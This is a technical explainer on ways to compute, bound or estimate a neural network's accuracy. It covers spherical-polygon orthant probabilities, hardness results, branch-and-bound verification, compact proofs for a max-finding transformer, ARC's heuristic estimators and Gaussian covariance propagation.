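With two inputs, a cone is a wedge, and its probability is its angle divided by 2π. With three, the cone cuts a patch out of the surface of a sphere, and its probability is the patch's share of the surface. The edges of the patch are arcs of great circles, which makes it a spherical polygon. Girard's theorem gives the area on a sphere of radius 1. If the polygon has N corners with interior angles a₁, …, a_N in radians, then

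area = a₁ + … + a_N − (N − 2)π.

The angles of an N-sided polygon add up to (N − 2)π on a flat surface and to more on a unit sphere, where the excess equals the polygon's area. Dividing that area by 4π, the area of the whole sphere, gives the probability.

The proof starts with a triangle. Two great circles that cross at an angle θ enclose two opposite slices of the sphere, like segments of an orange, each with an area of 2θ. A triangle with angles A, B and C has three such pairs of slices, with a total area of 4(A + B + C). Together, the slices cover the triangle and its mirror image on the far side three times each, and the rest of the sphere once. If the triangle's area is T, then 4(A + B + C) = 4π + 4T, so T = A + B + C − π. A polygon with N corners can be cut into N − 2 triangles.

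The theorem gives the right answer in cases where we already know it. The lists whose three numbers are all positive form an octant, which meets the sphere in a triangle with three right angles. The triangle's area is 3π/2 − π = π/2, so the probability is 1/8, as expected for three independent signs. The ordering x(0) > x(1) > x(2) is defined by two half-spaces. Their normals, the directions at right angles to their boundaries, are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). These are 120 degrees apart, so the boundaries meet at an interior angle of 60 degrees. The patch is a slice with two corners and area π/3 + π/3 = 2π/3. The probability is therefore 1/6, which is correct because all six orderings are equally likely.

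Adding the condition x(1) > 0 turns the slice into a triangle with angles of 60, 45 and 135 degrees. Their sum exceeds 180 degrees by 60 degrees, or π/3, so the probability is 1/12. Symmetry gives the same answer, because changing every sign and reversing the list preserves the ordering but flips the sign of the middle number, so that number is positive in half the cases.

To apply the theorem to a term of the sum, a program must find the polygon's corners. Any two boundaries cross at two opposite points on the sphere, and a crossing point is a corner if it satisfies all the other inequalities. With 13 half-spaces, there are 78 pairs of boundaries and 156 points to test. Wu also gives a faster method, which adds the half-spaces one at a time and keeps an ordered list of the current corners. If the inequalities conflict, the term is zero.

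Most of the terms are zero. In a network that Wu trained, with three neurons and three numbers, 97.7% of the 3,072 terms are zero because their inequalities conflict, which leaves about 70. The ten largest account for almost all of the accuracy. With four neurons, 99.6% of the 24,576 terms are zero. Calculations of this size are fast enough that Wu could train small networks directly on their exact accuracy.

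### Where the exact method stops

For the 432-weight network, which has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, the sum has up to 90 × 2¹⁶⁰ terms, or about 10⁵⁰. Skipping the impossible patterns helps, but not enough. At the first step, for example, the 16 neurons depend only on the sign of x(0), so they have two possible patterns instead of 65,536. More generally, k boundaries through the origin can cut t-dimensional space into at most

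2 × [C(k − 1, 0) + C(k − 1, 1) + … + C(k − 1, t − 1)]

pieces, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. With 16 neurons, this allows at most 32 pieces at the second step and 55,648 at the tenth. Multiplying the limits for all ten steps gives about 10³³ regions. This is only an upper bound, and the true number may be much lower, but nothing suggests that it is small enough to enumerate. Several published algorithms start from one region and move to its neighbours, so they never visit an impossible pattern. Their running time still grows with the number of regions that do exist.

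The cones themselves are another obstacle. In orthant language, Girard's theorem for a triangle becomes

probability = 1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁₂ + arcsin ρ₁₃ + arcsin ρ₂₃)/(4π),

where the ρs are the correlations between three Gaussian variables that must all be positive. Wu knows of no general formula that works in every dimension, even for the simplest cones, which have as many half-spaces as there are inputs. An old technique due to the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli roughly halves the dimension of the integral, but for ten inputs that still leaves about five dimensions to integrate numerically. Integrating directly over a region with many flat sides typically involves drawing random points inside it, as Chaudhari and Moura point out. An exact formula for the accuracy could therefore end up being evaluated by sampling.

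One way to avoid a term-by-term sum is to look for structure that many regions share. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. In the 432-weight network, its researchers found two neurons that affect each other but receive almost nothing from the rest. If m and r are the values of these neurons, reading a number x changes them to approximately

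m → ReLU(m + r) and r → ReLU(x − m − r).

Both start at zero. After the first number, m is 0 and r is x(0) if that is positive and 0 otherwise. After the second, m is the old value of r, and r is the amount by which x(1) exceeds that value, or 0 if it doesn't. After each number, m + r is the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. With ten numbers, these two neurons alone have 1,024 possible activation patterns, since each number may or may not be a new maximum, but a single formula describes them all.

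ARC found similar formulas for three more neurons. One holds approximately the difference between the largest number so far and the latest one. The other two hold the same difference, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. Using the idea of leaving one number out, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But 11 of the trained network's 16 neurons remain unexplained, most of them densely connected. The formulas for the other five are approximate, and nobody has worked out how much the approximation errors affect the accuracy. So ARC has no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that can compete with sampling.

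### What is known about hardness

A cleverer algorithm might compute the exact accuracy without going through the regions. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think no such algorithm is fast for every network, though the known theorems concern slightly different problems.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's linear regions is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer and no biases. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P, which few computer scientists believe is possible. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is hard. These results make it unlikely that any method of enumerating regions is fast in general, but a network's accuracy can be found without counting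 its regions. For example, the hand-built network's logits are x(1) − x(0) and x(0) − x(1), and these formulas are enough to determine its accuracy.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) shows that counting the inputs on which a network violates a given property is #P-complete, meaning it is in #P and is #P-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network so that each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula corresponds to one violation. If the property is that the network's answer is correct, and the inputs are finite in number and equally likely, dividing the count by the number of inputs gives the error rate.

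Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that networks with only a few neurons per layer can still be hard to analyze exactly if they have many layers. Their networks take a single number as input, and its base-4 digits encode a truth assignment, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. With three neurons per layer, counting the encoded inputs on which the output is zero is already #P-complete. They also prove that, with four neurons per layer, deciding whether some real input between 0 and 1 produces an output that meets a given condition is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. Whether the counting result also extends to arbitrary real inputs is open.

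Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, study a network's average output when all its weights are known. They convert a Boolean formula with n variables into a network with three hidden layers whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 0 for every input in the unit cube. If some assignment does, the output is 1 near the corner of the cube that represents it, and the average over the cube is at least 1/(2 + δ)ⁿ for any small positive δ. Telling these cases apart by sampling takes roughly 2ⁿ runs of the network, about as many as there are assignments.

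Computing accuracy exactly is therefore hard too. Suppose this network classifies an input as "yes" when its output exceeds ½, and the correct label is always "no". Its accuracy on inputs drawn uniformly from the cube is exactly 1 if no assignment satisfies the formula, and less than 1 otherwise. So a fast program that computed the exact accuracy of every such network would solve an NP-complete problem.

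Feischl and colleagues also limit how fast an approximation can improve, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is a widely believed conjecture that, for logical formulas with long clauses, essentially no method of checking whether the formula can be satisfied is faster than trying every assignment. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can guarantee, for every network of this kind, that its error relative to the typical size of the output shrinks faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of computing steps. Sampling achieves that rate up to logarithmic factors. The bound is somewhat weaker for two hidden layers, and for one hidden layer they give an algorithm that is faster than sampling.

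These theorems describe the worst case, using networks designed to encode hard problems. They don't address a recurrent network trained to find the second-largest number, whose exact accuracy might be easier to compute. A rough estimate is still easy to get by sampling, since 10,000 runs give any network's accuracy to within about one percentage point, 95% of the time. ARC's conjecture is compatible with the limit on approximation because it requires deduction only to match sampling, not to improve faster than it, and allows the estimator to receive helpful arguments along with the network. Feischl and colleagues leave open whether faster algorithms exist for some useful class of deeper networks.

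## Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Stopping the exact calculation early still gives lower and upper bounds on accuracy. Suppose the regions examined so far contain 90% of the total probability, made up of 85% where the network is right and 5% where it is wrong. Then its accuracy is at least 85% and at most 95%, whatever it does in the remaining regions.

A proof of this kind shows that the network's accuracy on the stated distribution is at least some number b. Neither an unlucky sample nor an unnoticed correlation can make this false. However, b may be far below the true accuracy. For example, 0% is a valid lower bound for every network.

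### Splitting the inputs into boxes

Probabilistic verification is the study of provable bounds on the probability that a network's output meets some condition. A common approach is branch and bound. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes a version that starts with a single box containing every input. At each round, the algorithm takes the undecided boxes with the most probability and computes a range for the output on each. If the whole range meets the condition, it adds the box's probability to the lower bound, which starts at 0. If none of the range does, it subtracts the probability from the upper bound, which starts at 1. If only part of the range does, it splits the box in two. The condition can involve the input as well as the output, so it can be "the network's answer is correct".

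The simplest way to find the range is interval arithmetic, which carries the smallest and largest possible values through each step. For example, ARC built a two-neuron network by hand for lists of two numbers. In one box of inputs, x(0) lies between 1 and 2 and x(1) lies between −1 and 0. After the first number, the first neuron holds a value between 1 and 2 and the second holds 0. At the next step, the first neuron receives between −3 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second receives between 1 and 3. The second logit is therefore higher on every list in the box, and the second position is correct because x(1) is the smaller number. The box has probability 0.136 × 0.341, or 4.6%, so it adds 4.6 percentage points to the lower bound.

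Interval arithmetic cannot settle whether the network is correct throughout a box that the line x(0) = x(1) crosses, because the correct answer and the network's answer both change there. These undecided boxes limit how fast the bounds can close. If a box contains the part of the line where both coordinates run from a to b, and a single Gaussian number falls between a and b with probability p, the box has probability at least p². When N boxes cover the line, their values of p add up to at least 1, so the squares add up to at least 1/N. Bringing the undecided probability below 1/13,000, the error rate of the trained ten-weight network, therefore takes more than 13,000 boxes along this line alone. Longer lists need even more boxes. If a boundary depends on all ten numbers in a list, halving the width of the boxes along it halves the undecided probability but takes about 2⁹ = 512 times as many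 boxes.

Boetius and colleagues tested their algorithm on networks that steer crewless aircraft away from collisions, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. For three of these networks, the table gives the guaranteed range for how often each violates a safety property when the inputs are uniformly distributed. The algorithm computed the ranges on a desktop computer without a graphics card, and a different program computed the exact rates on faster hardware.

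| | Network N4,3 | Network N4,9 | Network N5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Range after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Range after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

For the first network, 10,000 random runs would estimate the rate with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. This gives a narrower range than an hour of branch and bound, but the range is not guaranteed to contain the true rate.

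The number of inputs seems to affect the running time more than the number of neurons does. In another test, networks predicted from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the algorithm checked whether they favoured one sex. For networks with ten neurons, it finished within 30 minutes with up to seven input variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four variables, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones. However, the larger networks were no better at predicting income, so their decision boundaries may have been no more complicated.

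Later methods try to divide the input space more efficiently. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to decide where to cut. The method runs the network on random inputs, favours those whose outputs fall near the edge of the acceptable set, and fits a regression tree, which divides the space into boxes that roughly follow that edge. A separate program must then prove that each box is entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable, so a misleading sample can waste time but cannot produce a false bound. Li, Chen and colleagues report speedups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound.

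*BaB-prob* splits on neurons instead of inputs, separating the cases where a neuron's sum is negative from those where it is not. Enough of these splits would produce the linear regions of the exact method, but the algorithm stops once its bounds show whether the probability reaches a chosen threshold. Boetius and colleagues point out that splitting on neurons produces pieces that are no longer boxes, so their probabilities take a lot of computation.

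### A transformer that finds the largest number

None of these methods requires understanding how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether such understanding could make a proof shorter. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to find the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. All 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists are equally likely. Each network is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with only one layer and a single attention head. The head gives each number in the list a score and a weight proportional to e raised to that score, with the weights adding up to 1. It outputs the weighted average of the vectors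 it computes from the numbers. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

All the networks learned much the same algorithm. The attention score rises by about 1.24 with each step up in the number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The head then raises the logit of the number it attends to. For the list 12, 40, 36, 5, the 40 gets about 99% of the weight, and the network answers 40. If the 36 were a 39, it would get nearly a quarter of the weight, so lists whose two largest numbers are close are harder. The last number in the list also slightly affects the logits through a direct path around the attention head.

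Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for every network with this architecture, the number is no higher than the network's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program. The longest proof runs the network on every list, which takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy.

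The first shortcut relies on the weighted average. For the list 40, 5, 17, 12, we compare the logit of 40 with that of a wrong answer. Multiplying the difference by the sum of the weights before they are scaled to add up to 1 gives a sum with a separate term for each position. If the 17 helps the wrong answer more than the 5 does, replacing the 5 with another 17 can only help that answer further. For a different wrong answer, the 5 may help more, and then we replace the 17 with another 5 instead. So if the network is right on both 40, 5, 5, 12 and 40, 17, 17, 12, it must be right on the original list.

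The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For each of the roughly 87,000 such combinations, it assumes the least favourable order, which covers the small effects of position. The proof takes about 34 million operations, a four-millionth of the number brute force needs, and the average bound is 95.3%. The bound is somewhat below the true accuracy because, when the network fails on one of these lists, the proof has to count every mixture that depends on it as an error, even those the network gets right.

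### Why shorter proofs gave weaker bounds

To go further, the program must avoid combinations of three numbers altogether. A number four below the largest gets less than 1% of the largest number's weight, so it hardly matters which number it is. The program can therefore group all the numbers at least some chosen distance below the largest and assume the worst case for them. If any other number is closer to the largest than that, the program counts the list as an error.

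Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies in all. These are some of the main ones, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks:

| What the program does | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Checks three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Checks two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also simplifies the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
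| Uses the cheapest error bounds for both | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last three strategies save no operations overall at this network size. In larger networks, they let parts of the calculation need fewer operations, but Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to check the copying step.

The bounds weaken because each shortcut replaces a calculation with a worst case, and the worst cases of different parts may not occur together. For example, suppose one part of the network adds k to a logit and another subtracts k, where k depends on the input and ranges from −10 to 10. The total is always 0. A program that finds the minimum of each part separately gets −10 twice, which proves only that the total is at least −20. One remedy is to find the average effect of one part, move it into the other, and take separate worst cases only for what remains. Without this remedy, the bound for two numbers at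 a time falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

A more accurate explanation of the network reduces the loss. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with a simple pattern that depends almost entirely on the number being scored. Among these proofs, which are all the same length, the bounds tended to be higher for networks whose scores were closer to the pattern.

The method remains practical for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is infeasible. Checking three numbers at a time takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. Sampling puts the true accuracy at about 99.5%.

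### Errors that look random

The most serious obstacle is in the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. Before a final rescaling, the score rises by about 7 each time the number increases by one. Gross and colleagues separated the main patterns in the four matrices from the remainders, which look like noise. In the network they studied most closely, the product of the remainders changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, about a quarter of that rise.

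Finding that figure requires multiplying the remainders together. A shorter proof has to avoid that multiplication, so it needs a bound computed from the separate matrices. Multiplying their Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) gives a bound of 2,732. That is about 390 steps, but the numbers only go up to 63. Using instead the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector gives about 43. A method that Gross and colleagues devised gives 5.67 if the program does some of the multiplication, and 97 if it does none.

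An error of 97 corresponds to about 14 steps, so the proof can rely on the scores only when every smaller number in the list is at least about 14 below the largest, which is true of about 40% of lists. A proof that uses this error bound, along with a shortcut for the direct path, guarantees that the network's accuracy is at least 29.3%. Using the method that needs more computation only for the scores raises the guarantee to 78.4%.

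The gap arises because each entry in the product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If every term has size ε, the total is 32,768ε when they all have the same sign, but typically √32,768 ε, or about 181ε, when they are uncorrelated. These networks are much closer to the uncorrelated case, but a proof has to rule out the case where all the signs match. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

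Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another bottleneck, which is that people have had to write each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers of the first as combinations of a few features. The error of this description after each layer is at most

K × (error before the layer) + (new error),

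where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds the same new error, the bound after ten layers is 1,023 times that error.

The researchers applied this to a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for single feed-forward layers, but none for the whole model. One source of error is that several features can affect the same neuron at once. Penalizing this when training the crosscoder raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in the quality of the description, but the researchers still could not obtain a meaningful bound for the whole model.

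Compact proofs have worked better for comparing explanations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites a 2025 result by Wilson Wu and colleagues on networks trained on group operations, a family of rules for combining two elements that includes addition on a clock face. A more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for such comparisons because they measure an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof.

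### Giving up the guarantee

ARC funded the work on the transformer, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof would have to allow for every possible interaction, even those that have nothing to do with why the network works. It says a proof of the twin prime conjecture faces the same difficulty.

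ARC instead applies the presumption of independence to errors like those in the attention scores. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3, and 100 errors, each 0.1 in size, could each raise or lower that lead. In the worst case they add up to 10, so a proof that uses only their sizes has to count this input as a failure. If the errors are uncorrelated, their total has a standard deviation of 1. Under a Gaussian approximation, the total has about a 0.13% chance of overturning the lead, so the estimate counts the input as 99.87% correct.

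Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic estimator for the largest-number transformer. It roughly follows the proof that checks three numbers at a time, but it approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the bounds from the shortened proofs.

Unlike the proofs, the estimator has no protection against mistakes in the explanation. Misunderstanding the attention head would have made Gross and colleagues' bounds lower but still true, whereas Wu's estimate may be too high if it leaves out a correlation, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error. Training could produce such a correlation because it adjusts all the weights together. The proofs also bound the accuracy on separate groups of lists, so they provide a bound for any other distribution over the same lists. An estimate that relies on errors averaging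 out over uniformly random lists may be badly wrong if someone chooses the lists adversarially.

However, a lower bound gives little information about a network's actual accuracy. The 95.3% bound allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, nearly 60 times the real rate of 0.08%. Lower bounds also can't show which of two networks is more accurate, because the one with the higher bound may have the lower accuracy. A bound is most useful when someone needs to know that accuracy exceeds a fixed threshold and the bound is above that threshold.

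Even then, the guarantee may not cover the network as it runs on a computer. The proofs for the transformer assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and Gross and colleagues left this gap for later work. The rounding errors are normally tiny, but in *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) fooled every verifier they tested with networks built to detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly.

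For large networks, researchers must currently choose between a guarantee too weak to use and an estimate that might be wrong. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might address the accumulating errors by replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case.

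## Approximating each layer's activations with a Gaussian

The exact method and the proofs both have to account for every input. An estimate can avoid this by keeping only a summary of how the activations are distributed at each layer. Wu calls this kind of calculation a deduction-projection estimate, after the two steps it alternates between. A deduction step computes exactly how one operation of the network changes the current distribution. The result is usually too complicated to use in the next step, so a projection step replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family, and this replacement is the only source of error.

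Covariance propagation uses Gaussians as the simpler family. A Gaussian over n activations is completely determined by its mean vector μ and its n × n covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal holds the variances. For a layer of 16 neurons, as in the 432-weight network, there are 16 means and 136 different variances and covariances, compared with up to about 10³³ regions for the exact method.

### The formulas for one layer

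A network's linear steps are easy. If the activations x have mean μ and covariance Σ, then Ax + b has

mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ,

where Aᵀ is the matrix A with its rows and columns swapped. A linear function of a Gaussian is still Gaussian, so this step needs no projection.

ReLU does need one. Suppose the sum z that reaches a neuron is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let α = μ/σ. Write φ for the standard Gaussian density and Φ(α) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below α. Then

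E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(α) + σφ(α),

E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α),

and the variance is the second expression minus the square of the first. For a standard Gaussian input, μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the mean is φ(0) = 0.399, the mean square is ½, and the variance is 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341.

The neuron's output is far from Gaussian, since it is zero half the time and never negative. Covariance propagation replaces it with a Gaussian of mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, which puts 25% of its probability below zero. If the next neuron subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again, its true average output is 0.083, but covariance propagation gives 0.046.

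The reason for matching the mean and variance is that this gives the closest Gaussian by a standard measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence of a Gaussian with density g from a distribution with density p is the average of ln p(x) − ln g(x) when x comes from p. Only the second term depends on the choice of Gaussian. If p has mean m and variance v, and the Gaussian has mean c and variance s², that term contributes

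½ ln(2πs²) + (v + (m − c)²)/(2s²).

This is smallest when c = m and s² = v, and the same argument works for mean vectors and covariance matrices. The divergence itself is infinite after a ReLU, because no Gaussian gives any probability to the single value zero, but minimizing the expression above still gives the same Gaussian.

### The covariance of two neurons

The hard part is the covariance between two neurons after ReLU. It depends on the average of ReLU(z₁)ReLU(z₂), which is an integral over the quarter of the plane where both sums are positive. In general, the answer involves the probability that two correlated Gaussian numbers both fall below given values, and no elementary formula exists for that. When both means are zero, the covariance simplifies to

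(σ₁σ₂/2π) × [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π/2 + arcsin ρ) − 1],

where ρ is the correlation between z₁ and z₂.

In other cases, one can integrate numerically. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, reduce the problem to an integral over a single variable. For standard Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, the probability that one is below h and the other below k is

Φ(h)Φ(k) + (1/2π) ∫ exp(−(h² + k² − 2hk sin θ)/(2 cos² θ)) dθ,

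with θ running from 0 to arcsin ρ. Evaluating the integrand at ten points is enough for their purposes. Wu would not object even to random sampling here, on the grounds that a two-dimensional space is small enough to explore thoroughly, so there is little need to generalise to unseen regions.

Wu also describes a way to avoid the integral, which is to apply ReLU to one neuron at a time and project back to a Gaussian after each. This requires only the covariance between a neuron that has been through ReLU and one that has not, which is the old covariance multiplied by Φ(α) for the first neuron. Once both neurons have had their turn, their covariance is

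Cov(z₁, z₂) Φ(α₁) Φ(α₂).

Wu expects this to be less accurate than numerical integration, because it makes so many more projections.

A third approach is a series. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, prove that the covariance after the activation function is

Σ (ρᵏ/k!) × (σ₁ᵏ ∂ᵏm₁/∂μ₁ᵏ) × (σ₂ᵏ ∂ᵏm₂/∂μ₂ᵏ), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

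where m₁ and m₂ are the neurons' mean outputs, as functions of the mean inputs μ₁ and μ₂. For ReLU, the derivative of m with respect to μ is Φ(α). The k = 1 term is therefore the same expression that the one-at-a-time method gives, and the later terms supply what that method leaves out. With zero means and unit variances, the series gives:

| Correlation ρ | One term | Two terms | Four terms | Exact covariance |
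|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0250 | 0.0258 | 0.0258 | 0.0258 |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.1449 | 0.1453 | 0.1453 |
| 1 | 0.2500 | 0.3296 | 0.3362 | 0.3408 |
| −1 | −0.2500 | −0.1704 | −0.1638 | −0.1592 |

The series works best when neurons are only weakly correlated. In a random network with n neurons per layer, the correlation between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so a few terms are enough. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* uses the exact formula for variances and the series only for covariances.

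Whichever method handles the ReLUs, computing AΣAᵀ takes on the order of n³ operations per layer, while running the network on one input takes about n². Covariance propagation therefore takes about as much compute as running the network on a number of sampled inputs proportional to n.

### A network worked by hand

In ARC's hand-built network for lists of two numbers, the two neurons receive x(0) and −x(0) at the first step. Both inputs are standard Gaussian, so after ReLU each output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. One of the two outputs is always zero, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159.

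At the next step, the first neuron receives x(1) minus its own previous value plus the other neuron's. This sum has mean 0 and variance 1 + 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.159 = 2, which is correct because the sum equals x(1) − x(0). Without the covariance term, the variance would be 1.68. The second neuron receives the same sum with the opposite sign. After ReLU, both neurons have mean 0.564 and variance 0.682, and their covariance is −0.318. The first logit is the first neuron minus the second, so it has mean 0 and variance 2, and the second logit is its negative.

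All of this is correct, but it shows only that the network picks each position half the time, not how often its pick is right. To find the accuracy, we have to start the calculation from the lists that share a given correct answer.

### From logits to a probability of being right

Suppose that there are two possible answers, and consider only the inputs for which a particular one is correct. The margin is the correct logit minus the wrong one. If the logits are jointly Gaussian with means m₁ (correct) and m₂ (wrong), variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance c, then the margin is Gaussian too, and

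Pr[margin > 0] = Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(v₁ + v₂ − 2c)).

With means of 2 and 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, this comes to Φ(2), or 97.7%. Ignoring the covariance would give 92.1%. Kuang and Lin suggest using this calculation to find how often random noise in an input makes a classifier score a particular wrong answer above the correct one. To get overall accuracy, we repeat the calculation for each correct answer and average the results, weighted by how often each answer is correct.

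With more than two possible answers, the correct logit must exceed all the others. For lists of ten numbers, this means finding the probability that nine correlated Gaussian margins are all positive, which is another orthant probability. If the logits are Gaussian, the pairwise formula still bounds the chance of an error. It is at least the largest of the nine probabilities that a particular wrong logit exceeds the correct one, and at most their sum.

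In the hand-built network, the first position is correct when x(1) > x(0). On those lists, x(0) has mean −0.564 and x(1) has mean 0.564. Both have variance 0.682, and their covariance is 0.318. Carrying these numbers through the network with exact covariances gives a margin with mean 2.257 and variance 2.907. The formula then gives

Φ(2.257/√2.907) = Φ(1.324) = 90.7%.

The result is the same when the second position is correct, so the estimated accuracy is 90.7%. The true accuracy is 100%.

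The approximation gets the margin's mean and variance exactly right, so the error comes from the Gaussian's shape rather than from the ReLU steps. The real margin is twice the difference x(1) − x(0), which on these lists is always positive and follows one half of a bell curve. A full bell curve with the same mean and variance has 9.3% of its probability below zero. An error that large would hide an error rate like the trained network's, which is one in 13,000. Wu's estimator for these networks deals with the problem by conditioning on half-spaces as it goes, so it doesn't have to blur the boundary between right and wrong answers from the start.

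More generally, the mean and variance of a margin don't determine how often it is positive. All three of these margins have mean 2 and standard deviation 1:

| Distribution of the margin | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 97.7% |
| 1 or 3, equally often | 100% |
| 2.5 on 80% of inputs, just below 0 on the rest | about 80% |

A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability is at least 80%, so the Gaussian answer could be up to 17.7 percentage points too high even if covariance propagation got the mean and variance right. In a deep network it usually gets them wrong, because the same problem arises at every hidden layer. Kuang and Lin give an example in which a hidden value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next neuron switches on only if that value exceeds 3, which never happens. But the Gaussian with the same mean and variance,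 both 1, exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, and a large weight on the next neuron can make the resulting output error arbitrarily large.

The central limit theorem is the usual justification for the Gaussian approximation. A neuron in a wide network adds up many activations, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to Gaussian even if the quantities themselves are not. This argument applies quite well to a wide network with random weights but poorly to a network with two neurons. Training can also weaken the argument for a wide network by making the activations depend on one another.

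### How the method developed

According to Wright and colleagues, the formulas for the mean and variance after a ReLU were used in neural networks as early as 1999, in a paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton on networks with noisy units. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, applied the formulas to image-processing networks to estimate their uncertainty in a single pass. To reduce computation, they tracked variances but not covariances, treating the neurons in each layer as independent. This can cause large errors. If 100 neurons all hold the same standard Gaussian value, their average has variance 1, but assuming independence gives 0.01.

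Wright and colleagues restored the covariances with their series, which works for ReLU and several other activation functions. They tested it on a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In each of 200 trials, they added Gaussian noise to one image and compared the calculated mean and variance of every logit with those from 75,000 random runs. On average, the sampled variance was 0.1% to 0.9% above the calculated one, depending on the logit. With an earlier method that approximates the network by a simpler function, the gap was 38% to 73%. So the Gaussian approximation can work well in a trained network. But the inputs in each trial were noisy copies of a single image, which makes them Gaussian by construction, and the test did not measure accuracy.

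The evidence on depth is mixed. In random networks with eight layers of 100 neurons, Wright and colleagues found that the sampled variance was on average only 1.6% above the calculated one. But *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026), which concerns networks with uncertain weights, reports that errors compound with depth, and that an older approximation by Anqi Wu and colleagues is badly distorted after five layers. It also says that the series needs at least four terms to outperform that approximation. In Wright and colleagues' own test, on pairs of ReLU neurons with a correlation of 0.5, one term was enough. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for the older approximation.

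Kuang and Lin replaced the series with exact formulas for ReLU and four other activation functions. They note that the statistician Bengt Muthén published another derivation of the ReLU result in 1990. With a single hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the formulas give the exact mean and covariance of the output, but with more layers the projections introduce errors. The method still did far better than the common shortcut of treating the whole network as linear near the average input. Kuang and Lin tested both on a wide range of networks, measuring each one's divergence from the Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. When the inputs varied widely, the shortcut's divergence was typically about 340 times larger.

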